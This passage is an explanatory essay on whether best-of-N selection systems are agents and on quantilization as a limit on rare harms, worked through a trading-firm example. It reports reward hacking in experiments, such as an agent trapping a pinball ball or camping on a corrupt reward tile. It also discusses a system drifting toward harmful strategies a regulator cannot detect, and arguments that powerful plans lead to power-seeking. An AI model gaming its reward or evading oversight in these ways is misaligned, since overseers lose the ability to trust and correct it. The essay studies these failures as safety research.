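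Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. A firm with a fixed scorer would likewise have to include the people who build and replace its scorers for its system to count as an agent.

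The test can also be used to identify which part of the system has the goal, but the result depends on how detailed the analysis is. Kenton and colleagues analyze a learning system with two parts, a "critic" that predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" that takes the action the critic rates highest. When the effects of actions change, the critic responds directly, and the actor responds only because the critic's ratings have changed. In a detailed analysis, the two parts are separate agents. The critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor for high ratings, so neither has reward itself as its goal. In a coarser analysis, with fewer variables, they form a single agent that tries to influence the reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward.

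The firm's scorer resembles the critic, and its filter resembles the actor. The firm trains the scorer to predict accurately, and the filter only picks the highest number. Someone who inspected each part separately might find nothing that pursues profit, although the two together select for it. This qualifies the claim that the goal is in the selection criterion. The criterion determines what the system selects for, but the score affects the firm's trades only because something acts on it.

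The text scorer and the profit scorer both read only a description of each strategy, but they differ in how the firm obtained the ratings. The text score seems to be a clear failure because a change in what the strategies do would not change how well the proposals read. Kenton and colleagues explain why the source of the ratings matters when they discuss a proposal for recommender systems, which choose what content to show people. The proposal was to score content by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers train that model on how past users reacted, a change in how content influences people will change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. Similarly, if the firm trained its text scorer on which past proposals made money, the ratings would depend on the strategies' effects.

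A weakness of this test is that its verdict depends on how the analyst describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a variable out of the model can change which of the others count as decisions or goals. MacDermott and colleagues object that the same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on whether the analyst includes separate variables for the rules that govern its surroundings. They concede that their own measure uses only behavior under the observed conditions, so it may mistake something that correlates with the goal for the goal itself.

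### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options and get a rating for each, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and each action has consequences and affects what it can do next. In Demski's account, the most basic form of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, and it is weak because it makes only one pass.

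Best-of-N is selection in this sense, because discarding 999 strategies wastes only computing time. Trading is different because the firm cannot try a strategy on the market and then undo the trades if prices crash.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program must play one game well, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves, which is selection. Demski writes that search inside a controller is the best method people know for building a powerful controller, and that such a system seems clearly agent-like. He suspects that systems start to become agent-like before they use search, since plants achieve complicated goals without it.

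A selector succeeds if it finds options that its model of the world rates highly, whereas a controller succeeds only if it gets good results in the world. If the firm's scorer greatly overrates a strategy, the filter can select perfectly while the firm loses money.

When the system only advises, it selects a strategy and leaves control to the trader. With automatic execution, the system selects a strategy and then acts once to start it, although the strategy may react to prices for months, as a thermostat reacts to temperature. The daily cycle, like the chess program, is a controller with a selection process inside it.

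Demski does not regard the distinction between selection and control as settled. He considers whether it depends on feedback being perfect or imperfect, or on whether only the final result matters or every step does, and finds counterexamples to both. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

### The verdicts

| Arrangement | Does it maximize over its menu? | Does a profit goal predict its choices? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Selection or control? |
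|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Yes, over recommendations | Only as far as the trader follows the advice | Only if someone updates the scorer | Selection, with the trader in control |
| Automatic execution | Yes | Very well, for an observer who knows the batch | Only if someone updates the scorer | Selection, then a single act |
| Daily cycle | Yes, one day at a time | Very well, with more evidence each day | Yes, because the scorer learns from results | Control, with selection inside |
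| Text score | Yes, but over quality of writing | Hardly at all | No, unless the ratings came from effects | Selection, then a single act |

The daily cycle qualifies as a maximizing agent, but it maximizes only over what the generator proposes. Automatic execution qualifies when the scorer can take in new information. The text score does not make the firm's system a profit maximizer, though the system could still do harm if a well-written proposal were dangerous. In the advice arrangement, the system does all the maximizing but leaves the action to a person, who may or may not add judgment.

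### A planner that proposes at random

If a generator needed some goal of its own before the whole could be an agent, a robot planner called random shooting should fail every test. Nagabandi and colleagues describe the method in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017). The planner draws K random sequences of actions, each H steps long. A learned model of the world predicts the states s that each sequence a would lead to, and a reward function r, which encodes the task, rates them. The planner then picks

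a* = argmax Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), with the sum taken over the H steps.

The robot carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes where it has ended up, and starts again with new random sequences. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains that replanning from the robot's actual position keeps the model's errors from accumulating. Researchers still use the method. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it for its simplicity, since only the model of the world has to be learned.

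A toy example shows how purposeful the result can be. A robot on a long line can step left or right, and its task is to get as far to the right as possible. At each turn, the planner draws 128 sequences of ten steps, choosing each step by a fair coin flip, and selects the sequence that its model predicts will end farthest to the right. The robot takes the first step of that sequence, and the planner then draws again. The sequences on average end where they began, but the best of 128 usually contains eight or nine steps to the right, so its first step goes right about 89 percent of the time. After 100 turns, the robot is on average 77 steps to the right of its starting point.

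On the prediction test, the planner's MEG with respect to moving right is about 34 out of a possible 69 over those 100 turns. A robot that followed the coin flips directly would score zero. The planner also passes the causal test, as long as its model is up to date. If someone reverses the controls so that "left" moves the robot right, and corrects the model to match, the robot starts choosing "left" and keeps moving right. In Demski's terms, the planner is a controller that uses selection internally.

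If nobody corrects the model, the robot heads left as steadily as it used to head right. It observes its position at every turn, but it uses those observations only to locate itself, so its model still has the effects of its actions backwards. Fresh observations are therefore not enough to pass the causal test. The firm's daily cycle passes because its scorer learns from the results of trades. A version that only read in each morning's prices would fail, like the thermostat with the rewired heater.

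Random proposals limit what the planner can achieve. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) reports that the method works poorly for long plans and for many possible actions, because a random sequence often does not lead to meaningful behavior. One remedy is to sample in several rounds, each concentrating on the kinds of sequences that scored well in the previous round. This makes the planner stronger, but the generator's proposals then depend on the score.

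Designers can instead restrict the generator by hand. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used 128 random sequences of 100 steps, each with a random number of turns followed by steps forward. Choosing freely among three actions at every step would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. The restriction leaves just 201 if all the turns in a sequence go the same way. A robot that uses this bounded generator can still choose where to go.

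Random shooting shows that a system can be an agent even though its generator has no goal, but not that every generator with a filter is an agent. The random-shooting planner also scores candidates by their predicted effects, acts on the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process as the situation changes. The firm's daily cycle has all three features, whereas the advice arrangement has only the first.

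### Natural selection

Natural selection is harder to classify. Random mutation supplies new variants, and selection filters organisms by how well they survive and reproduce. This produces results that look designed, such as the spines that protect a cactus from being eaten. Unlike the firm's scorer, natural selection predicts nothing. A variant spreads or disappears because of what has happened to the organisms that carry it.

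In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines whether biologists are entitled to talk about evolution in terms of agents and goals. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of the book, Okasha distinguishes describing the products of natural selection this way from describing the process this way. A biologist can reasonably treat a cactus as if it had the goal of surviving and its spines were part of its strategy. Okasha thinks describing natural selection itself as an agent often goes too far and causes confusion.

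Natural selection does not reliably maximize anything. Okasha reviews several mathematical models in which it appears to maximize fitness and finds that they rest on restrictive assumptions. In his view, theory does not justify the claim that it maximizes fitness in general, and biologists have to show case by case that a trait is an adaptation. Natural selection therefore does worse on the decision-theoretic test than the firm's filter, which always returns the top candidate.

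The causal test gives a more favorable result. If spines stopped deterring animals, plants that spent resources growing them would tend to leave fewer offspring, and spines would become rarer over many generations. The process responds to changes in a trait's effects, much as a training process does, but only after those effects have occurred. A firm that worked this way would have to trade on every strategy and keep the ones that had made money.

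Demski counts natural selection as a selection process, and one far more powerful than a simple filter because it repeats. But he also treats it as an awkward case for his distinction, because selection is supposed to be a search in which only the final output matters, whereas in evolution every trial is an organism that really lives or dies.

Okasha holds that an organism must have "unity of purpose" to count as an agent, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its fitness. Genes that spread at the expense of the organism carrying them break that unity. Wilson replies that unity is a matter of degree, and that people remain agents despite much inner conflict.

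The condition is also useful for examining the firm's winning strategy. The filter selected the whole strategy for its predicted profit, but most of the strategy's features come from how the firm's traders used to work. One pass through a filter gives the strategy much less unity of purpose than millions of generations have given the cactus, so it may look less purposeful than the system that picked it.

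People can also easily see more purpose in a selected outcome than there is. The forum post *Optimisation*, which separates selective from predictive optimization, describes people who notice that their circumstances are suspiciously well arranged to harm them. They are often right about the pattern but overestimate how much design, and therefore malice, lies behind it. A regulator who discovers that the firm's strategy profits from a crash could likewise overestimate how much design and malice there was among its staff.

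### Whether the label matters

Some people think the difference between agents and other systems makes advanced AI controllable. In a proposal made online in 2022, for example, a future language model would write thousands of high-level plans for an ambitious task, rate them for feasibility, break them into steps and rate them again. This requires search and evaluation but, in the proposer's view, not an agent that maximizes utility. If that is right, people could get superhuman results from a system that has no goal of carrying out its own plans.

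The usual reply is that the plans themselves are dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, describes a hypothetical list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that would be bad for people, even if no agent had written the list. A person could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but would have to recognize them and might have to read a great many.

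Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Suppose someone picks a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. A plan that powerful is likely to include gathering resources and removing threats, and people use resources and pose threats.

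This is a thought experiment rather than a calculation, and it depends heavily on where the plans come from. The firm's model draws strategies like those the firm has already used, nearly all of which did no serious harm, rather than drawing from all the plans anyone could write down. Bensinger anticipates this objection and answers that if a system trained to imitate people became capable of such feats, it would probably not do them in a human way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a generator can stay within a familiar range and still propose something extraordinary.

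A comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, apparently by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, raises a different objection. The same argument made about curing cancer could be made about beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. It fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thinks the argument works for cancer has to explain what makes that task different. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do these tasks better, but doubted that they require one.

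Other commenters suggested that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the rest of the world. One of them imagined a planner that looks for the surest way to beat a grandmaster and recommends asking about his recent trip to Madrid, to hint at knowledge of his affair. An ordinary chess program would never do this, because it searches only legal moves and scores only board positions. Trading lacks these limits, because a strategy can make money by changing how other people behave, and a score based on profit would include that money.

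The reply is therefore right that a harmful plan is still harmful when a person carries it out instead of the planner. If the firm's top strategy would cause a crash, it would do so whether a trader or a program placed the orders. For this kind of harm, what the generator proposes and what the score rewards matter more than whether the system counts as an agent.

The label is more useful for predicting what happens when people try to stop the harm. Suppose a regulator begins to fine firms for trades that destabilize the market. A system with a fixed scorer will keep choosing the same strategies despite the fines until someone replaces the scorer. The daily cycle will lower those strategies' scores as they become less profitable. It may then switch to harmless strategies, or to harmful ones that the regulator does not detect, if those are in the batch and score higher. Nobody would have to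 design or intend the evasion. The causal test is therefore the most useful of the four for safety, because a system that passes it can adapt to the safeguards as well as to the market.

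## How far a bounded generator limits selection

However well the firm's system adapts to its surroundings, it can trade only on strategies its model proposes. A harmful strategy that the model never proposes cannot be selected, and there is a limit to how often a rarely proposed one can be. We can calculate both limits with elementary probability, without assuming anything about what the scorer rewards.

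### The N-fold bound

Let H be any set of outputs, such as all the strategies that do serious harm, and let p(H) be the probability that a single draw from the generator lands in H. Best-of-N can return an output from H only if at least one of its N draws lands there. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Each draw lands in H with probability p(H), so

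P(best-of-N returns an output from H) ≤ N × p(H).

Best-of-N therefore has an amplification factor of N, meaning it can make any output or set of outputs at most N times as likely as under the generator. The argument does not depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the scorer ranks every harmful strategy first.

In the trading example, p(H) is 1 in 100,000, so the bound for 1,000 draws is 1 percent. This is almost exactly the probability of selecting a harmful strategy in the worst case, where any harmful strategy in the batch wins. For 100,000 draws, the bound rises to 100 percent and no longer rules anything out, while the worst-case probability is 63 percent.

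Few outputs come near the full N-fold increase. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models to reproduce the results of best-of-N, derives the exact probability that the method returns a given output. When every single output is rare and no two have the same score, the formula reduces to a simple one. Best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by about N × uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score lower. For 1,000 draws, this gives:

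| Where the output ranks among everything the generator produces | Change in its probability |
|---|---|
| At the edge of the top 1 percent | × 0.04 |
| At the edge of the top 0.1 percent | × 368 |
| At the edge of the top 0.01 percent | × 905 |
| At the very top | × 1,000 |

Selection lowers the probability of any strategy outside roughly the top 0.7 percent of scores. If the firm's harmful strategies have middling scores, the filter almost never selects them.

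The system's behavior depends almost entirely on a small fraction of the generator's possible outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the same formula to show that with 64 draws, about half of all selections come from the top 1 percent of scores. A defect confined to that 1 percent would hardly change an average over the generator's outputs, but it could spoil about half of what the system returns. With 1,000 draws, only about 1 selection in 23,000 comes from outside the top 1 percent.

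Because the change depends only on rank, the firm can estimate it without knowing how likely the model was to write a particular strategy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* relies on this for models available only through an interface that returns answers but not their probabilities. The firm would draw a fresh pool of strategies and count how many score below the one in question.

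### Why the largest increase matters more than the average

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far a selection rule departs from its generator. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which the rule changes an output's probability, taken over the outputs that the rule returns. Wahi cites a proof that for best-of-N this is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 draws. Another rule with a KL divergence of 5.9 may not be as safe as best-of-1,000.

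That is badly wrong for rare harms. A rule with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000 could choose a harmful strategy 57 percent of the time, while best-of-1,000 would choose one at most 1 percent of the time. Because KL divergence is an average, it stays moderate even though the rule makes the harmful strategies about 57,000 times as likely.

Wahi gives a small example in which KL divergence even ranks two rules in the wrong order. Three outputs start out equally likely, and the scorer overrates the second. One rule changes their probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, while another changes them to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first rule's KL divergence from the original distribution is more than twenty times the second's, but the first rule makes the overrated output less likely, while the second makes it more likely.

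### When the generator cannot produce the harm

If p(H) is zero, N × p(H) is zero for every N. An argmax filter would then never lead the firm to trade on a harmful strategy of that kind, even if the firm drew a billion strategies or took the best of everything its model could write.

An ordinary language model gives some probability to nearly any text, so the firm has to build this protection in. It could make the model write strategies in a programming language that has no command for an order above a certain size, or it could discard oversized orders before scoring. Wahi notes that hard constraints of this type can remove an exploit more directly than a penalty does. For example, an AI system cannot copy from an answer key it has no access to.

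A constraint removes only the harm that somebody thought to describe. For example, a limit on order size does not stop a strategy that places a thousand small orders. Discarding a large share of the proposals also makes any harmful strategies that the check missed more common among those that remain. If the check rejects 99 percent of what the model writes, everything that passes becomes 100 times as common in the batch.

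### Top-quantile selection and its bound

Suppose the firm cannot rule the harm out but wants to keep it rare. It could use a quantilizer with fraction q. The quantilizer takes the highest-scoring possible outputs until their base probabilities add up to q, then picks one of them with probability proportional to its base probability.

For example, suppose the model proposes four strategies, W, X, Y and Z, listed from highest score to lowest, with probabilities of 2, 5, 33 and 60 percent. If q is 10 percent, the slice contains all of W, all of X, and 3 of Y's 33 percentage points. The quantilizer picks W 20 percent of the time, X 50 percent, Y 30 percent and Z never. W and X are ten times as likely as before, and Y is slightly less likely.

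This pattern is general. An output a that lies wholly inside the slice has its probability p(a) divided by q. An output on the boundary gets less than that, and an output below the boundary gets nothing. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every output a,

so the amplification factor is 1/q. The bound on harm follows in one step. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

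expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the generator.

Suppose each of the firm's harmful strategies causes $1 billion in damage and the others cause none. A random draw from the model then has an expected hidden cost of $10,000. Picking from the top 1 percent raises this to at most $1 million, and picking from the top 0.1 percent raises it to at most $10 million. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if every harmful strategy scores high enough to be in the slice it picks from.

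The cap also applies to a known weakness of satisficers, which is that they can choose to hand the firm's trading over to another program built to maximize profit. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid such a handover if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If handovers make up 1 in 100,000 of the model's proposals, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one in each selection.

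### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that, in one specific sense, the firm cannot improve on this. Suppose all the firm knows about the hidden cost is that it is never negative and averages k under the generator. For any selection rule with amplification factor t, the worst case is that all of the hidden cost falls on the output whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, which is t. If that output has base probability p, its cost must be k/p for the average to be k. The rule picks it with probability t × p, so the expected cost is t × k.

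A firm that wants to guarantee an expected cost of at most t × k must therefore use a rule that makes no output more than t times as likely. Under that cap, the firm gets the highest expected score by making the best output t times as likely, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, and any rule with a higher expected score has a weaker guarantee.

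Many plausible compromises between imitation and optimization do much worse. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers rules that pick the single output with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to past practice. Such a rule puts all its probability on one output, so if the model would write that output once in a billion draws, the amplification factor is a billion. When outputs vary continuously, for instance in the exact size of an order, any single one has a base probability of zero, and the possible harm has no upper limit.

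Top-quantile selection has since appeared in work on language models that does not mention Taylor. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) looked for the rule that maximizes expected score minus a penalty on any probability an output receives above M times its base probability. When the penalty is set at the highest possible score, the best rule is to sample from the top 1/M of outputs, which is a quantilizer.

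Taylor's result, however, depends on the firm knowing nothing about where the harm lies. If the firm knows, for example, that the harm nearly always involves borrowed money, it can use that knowledge to do better than a quantilizer.

### The width of the slice

A quantilizer with q = 1/N has an amplification factor of N, the same as best-of-N. If the firm replaces its argmax filter over 1,000 draws with a random pick from the top 0.1 percent, the worst-case probability of a harmful choice stays at about 1 percent, because the selection is just as narrow.

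In practice the firm cannot list every strategy its model might write, so it approximates a quantilizer by drawing N strategies and picking at random from the k best. The batch contains N × p(H) harmful strategies on average, and the firm picks each with probability at most 1/k, so the amplification factor is N/k. Sriraman and Block use this to increase the number of draws without adding risk. If the firm picks at random from the top N/M strategies in the batch (rounded up), the factor never exceeds M, however large N becomes.

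| Rule | Amplification factor | Harmful choice, worst case | Average share of outputs that score higher than the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| Random pick from top 10 of 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Random pick from top 1,000 of 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.10% |
| Random pick from top 100 of 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Best of 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% | 0.001% |

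The first three rules have the same worst-case risk, but the random picks rank almost twice as well on average. Best-of-100 sometimes draws a poor batch and returns something mediocre, whereas a random pick from a large batch nearly always comes from the intended slice. This modest advantage follows from Taylor's optimality result. The large differences in risk come from the width of the slice. Widening the slice reduces the firm's profit by an amount that depends on how its payoffs are distributed.

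The firm would get similar protection without the random pick. If it always traded on the tenth-best strategy in a batch of 1,000, the amplification factor would be about 132, compared with 100 when it chooses at random among the top ten. This works because the batch is random, so the tenth-best strategy is different every time. If the firm instead always took the tenth-best strategy from one fixed list, it would pick the same strategy every time, and the protection would disappear.

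A wider slice is also less safe against some harms. Suppose about 0.9 percent of the model's proposals score higher than the harmful strategies. Best-of-1,000 would almost never choose a harmful strategy, because the batch would nearly always contain something better. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would make the harmful strategies 100 times as likely as they were under the generator. The argmax filter is safer in that case, but a firm that does not know where the harm ranks can rely only on the worst-case figures.

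### What the guarantee requires

The bound is a multiple of the generator's own rate of harm, so the firm can calculate it only as accurately as it knows that rate. If the true rate is ten times what the firm believes, the worst case is ten times as bad as the firm calculated. MIRI stresses that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution.

Confirming that a rate is very low takes many samples. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the model's strategies are harmful, the firm would have to examine about 300,000 of them and find no harmful one. Finding none in 1,000 would show only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could choose a harmful strategy up to 30 percent of the time, and for best-of-1,000 the bound would allow a harmful choice every time. The rate may also change. A strategy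 that was harmless when the firm was small can move prices once the firm is large, even if the model writes it as often as before.

The proof also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which rules out hidden gains. Carey drops that assumption and splits an output's true performance into an explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it cannot see and which may be positive or negative. He assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the demonstrations, the past behavior that the system imitates. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still include it in the demonstrations.

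If the implicit reward can never exceed some amount c, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee:

expected true performance ≥ expected explicit reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The last term accounts for hidden gains. Suppose 99 percent of the firm's strategies bring an unrecorded benefit of $1,000 each, and the other 1 percent, which score highest, cause an unrecorded loss of $99,000 each. The average is zero, so the firm's past practice looks harmless. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would lose the firm $99,000 on every selection, because it would select only from the top-scoring 1 percent and exclude the strategies whose gains used to offset those losses.

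### When imitation or plain optimization is safer

Carey's second case reverses the assumption by limiting hidden harm to c and allowing hidden gains of any size. Taking the output with the highest explicit reward then guarantees that reward minus c. Pure imitation guarantees the average explicit reward of past behavior minus k. Carey proved that no other rule, including any quantilizer between these two, can guarantee more than the better of them.

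Suppose k is zero and the firm's best strategy has a predicted return of 8.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for its average strategy. If hidden harm can reduce the return by at most 2 percentage points, the best strategy guarantees 6.2 percent and beats imitation. If the harm can reach 4 points, the best strategy guarantees only 4.2 percent, and imitation is the safer choice.

In the third case, hidden gains and hidden harms are both unlimited, and only imitation has any guarantee. Any other rule must pick some outputs more often than past behavior did and others less often. The first group could contain an enormous harm and the second an equally enormous gain, which canceled out in the past but no longer do. This applies to a quantilizer with q at 99 percent as much as to an argmax filter.

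The first case seems the best match for the trading firm. A crash can do almost unlimited damage, while the unrecorded benefits of an ordinary strategy, such as making trading easier for others, are probably small. The match would be poor if many past strategies had protected the firm against large losses elsewhere in its business, because the scorer would not count that protection and a quantilizer might drop it. MIRI reports a related weakness that Taylor identified: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

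### Early experiments

The first tests used simple simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a program moved around a grid that had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard learning method, found the corrupt tile and spent almost all its time there. A quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward as Q-learning and far more true reward, though its results varied more from run to run. The best cutoff depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer might not know in advance.

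Carey's experiments two years later used harder tasks and human demonstrations. Each task had an explicit reward that a system could exploit:

| Task | Demonstrations | Explicit reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR: drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper-RR: make a simulated robot move forward | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
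| Video Pinball-RR: play an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey sorted the demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Carey describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning program that maximized the explicit reward.

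The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, and those with larger values of q did about as well as imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in Video Pinball-RR, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward.

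Carey suggests that practice may fall short of theory because the quantilizer learns from a sample of past behavior rather than the full distribution, and because the network imitates the selected demonstrations imperfectly. Sample size probably mattered too. One percent of 3,835 demonstrations is about 38, but one percent of 380 is about four, which is very few for learning pinball. Hopper-RR also had a helpful explicit reward, because the people controlling the robot tended to do better when it leaned forward.

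These results support the view that staying close to human behavior prevents crude exploits. They are weaker evidence for quantilizing, since plain imitation prevented the same exploits and did better in two of the three tasks. The experiments also did not test the case that matters most to the trading firm, where the harm is so rare that a few thousand demonstrations would probably contain no example of it.

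### Work since 2019

In December 2024, GreaterWrong's short reference page *Quantilization* still described the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build. That judgment now looks dated, because anyone who can run best-of-N with a language model can pick from the top ten outputs instead of taking the best one. Most recent experiments, however, concern a different selection rule.

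Soft selection draws N candidates and picks one with a probability that rises with its score, typically in proportion to e^(β × score). A large β gives nearly the same result as best-of-N, and a β near zero gives an almost even choice among the candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a version for language models.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The system scored each candidate action for safety and for progress on the task. Very sharp selection favored actions with overestimated scores, while very soft selection made too little use of the scores' useful information. No single value of β, which sets the sharpness, was best for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the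 improvement modest.

Soft selection also lacks the quantilizer's guarantee, because its choices depend on the size of the scores, not just their order. Suppose 999 strategies each have a predicted return of 8 percent and a harmful one has a predicted return of 20 percent. With β = 1 and scores in percentage points, soft selection picks the harmful strategy more than 99 percent of the time. Picking at random from the top ten would select it 10 percent of the time, however high its score.

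Sriraman and Block analyze top-quantile selection, but only theoretically. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method, and that the top-quantile version matches it without the danger of drawing too many samples. They expect best-of-N to remain more popular where that danger is not a concern.

Their measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer has a higher true reward than a random answer from the generator. This suits a chatbot whose worst answers are merely unhelpful, but not the trading firm, because a strategy that crashes the market counts as one loss, the same as a strategy that earns slightly less than average. If the firm chose a ruinous strategy 1 percent of the time, its win rate would fall by at most 1 percentage point.

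### Harm from combined outputs

Every bound so far applies to a single choice. Suppose the firm has two trading desks, and 1 percent of the strategies its model writes involve heavy sales of a thinly traded bond. The market can absorb the sales from one such strategy but not from two. If each desk drew its strategy at random, both would sell the bond one time in 10,000.

Now suppose each desk uses a quantilizer with q at 1 percent, and the bond strategies score highest. Each desk then always picks a bond strategy, so the crash is certain. Each quantilizer stays within its amplification factor of 100, but together they make the pair of choices 10,000 times as likely. A firm that examined the strategies one by one would find no hidden cost in any of them, so multiplying by 100 would still give it an expected hidden cost of zero.

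If each of T separate selections can make an outcome up to 1/q times as likely, together they can make a particular combination of outcomes up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. For best-of-N the limit is Nᵀ, so two desks that each take the best of 1,000 can make a particular pair up to a million times as likely. MIRI mentions this type of problem when it reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

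The problem arises only when harms interact. If the damage from two strategies is the sum of what each would do alone, the expected total is at most 1/q times what it would be under imitation, and the original guarantee still holds.

Mizuta's simulated market shows how much can depend on interaction, since any one of the 800 decisions in the manipulative sequence would have been unremarkable on its own. If the base distribution chose each time among buying, selling and doing nothing with equal probability, a rule that made no single decision more than three times as likely could still produce any sequence with certainty, making that sequence 3⁸⁰⁰ times as likely. A cap on single decisions would therefore not have prevented the manipulation. A cap on whole sequences would have made the manipulative sequence at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

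The trading firm scores complete strategies, so its cap covers how orders within a strategy interact. To cover interactions between the two desks as well, the firm would have to draw pairs of strategies, score each pair, and pick from the top 1 percent. Both desks would then sell the bond at most 1 percent of the time.

Extending this to longer periods soon removes most of the benefit of selection. If the firm spreads an amplification factor of 100 evenly over a year of 250 trading days, each day's choice can have a factor of only about 1.019. The firm would then discard the worst 2 percent of strategies every morning and pick at random from the rest, which is barely different from imitation. It can use stronger selection only if it is willing to assume that the harms of different days do not interact, or that they interact in ways it can describe.

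The firm also cannot cap combinations that include other people's choices. If ten firms license the same model and scorer, they will tend to favor the same strategies. A trade that is harmless when one firm makes it may be ruinous when all ten make it on the same morning, even if each firm has verified that its own bound holds.

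## What convex payoffs do to top-quantile selection

Widening the slice a quantilizer samples from makes it safer but also lets in weaker candidates. In some fields these are nearly as good as the best one, but in a convex domain they may be worth only a few percent as much. The tail index largely determines how much value a cautious firm gives up.

### The tail index

The usual model of a convex domain is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of outcomes that pay more than x is

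P(payoff > x) = (u/x)^α, for any x above u.

Here u is the smallest payoff and α is the tail index. With α = 2, payoffs above $10 million are 100 times as rare as payoffs above $1 million. With α = 1.5, they are only about 32 times as rare, so extreme payoffs matter more. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015), an essay on a venture capital blog, gives a simple model of how such payoffs arise. A startup's value grows at a steady rate g until its owners sell it, and the time until the sale is random, with an average of i years. Value is a convex function of time, so waiting times that are not very extreme can produce extreme values. At 26 percent a year, a startup sold after 4 years is worth 2.8 times its starting value, and one sold after 12 years is worth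 23 times. Sale values follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1/(g × i), or 0.96 for that growth rate and an average wait of 4 years.

Published figures can mislead because many authors report the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher than the tail index. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) examined 1,808 early-stage investments made through AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. The density exponent for the profitable ones was about 2.3, so their tail index is about 1.3. The exponents Reaction Wheel collected from many sources need the same correction.

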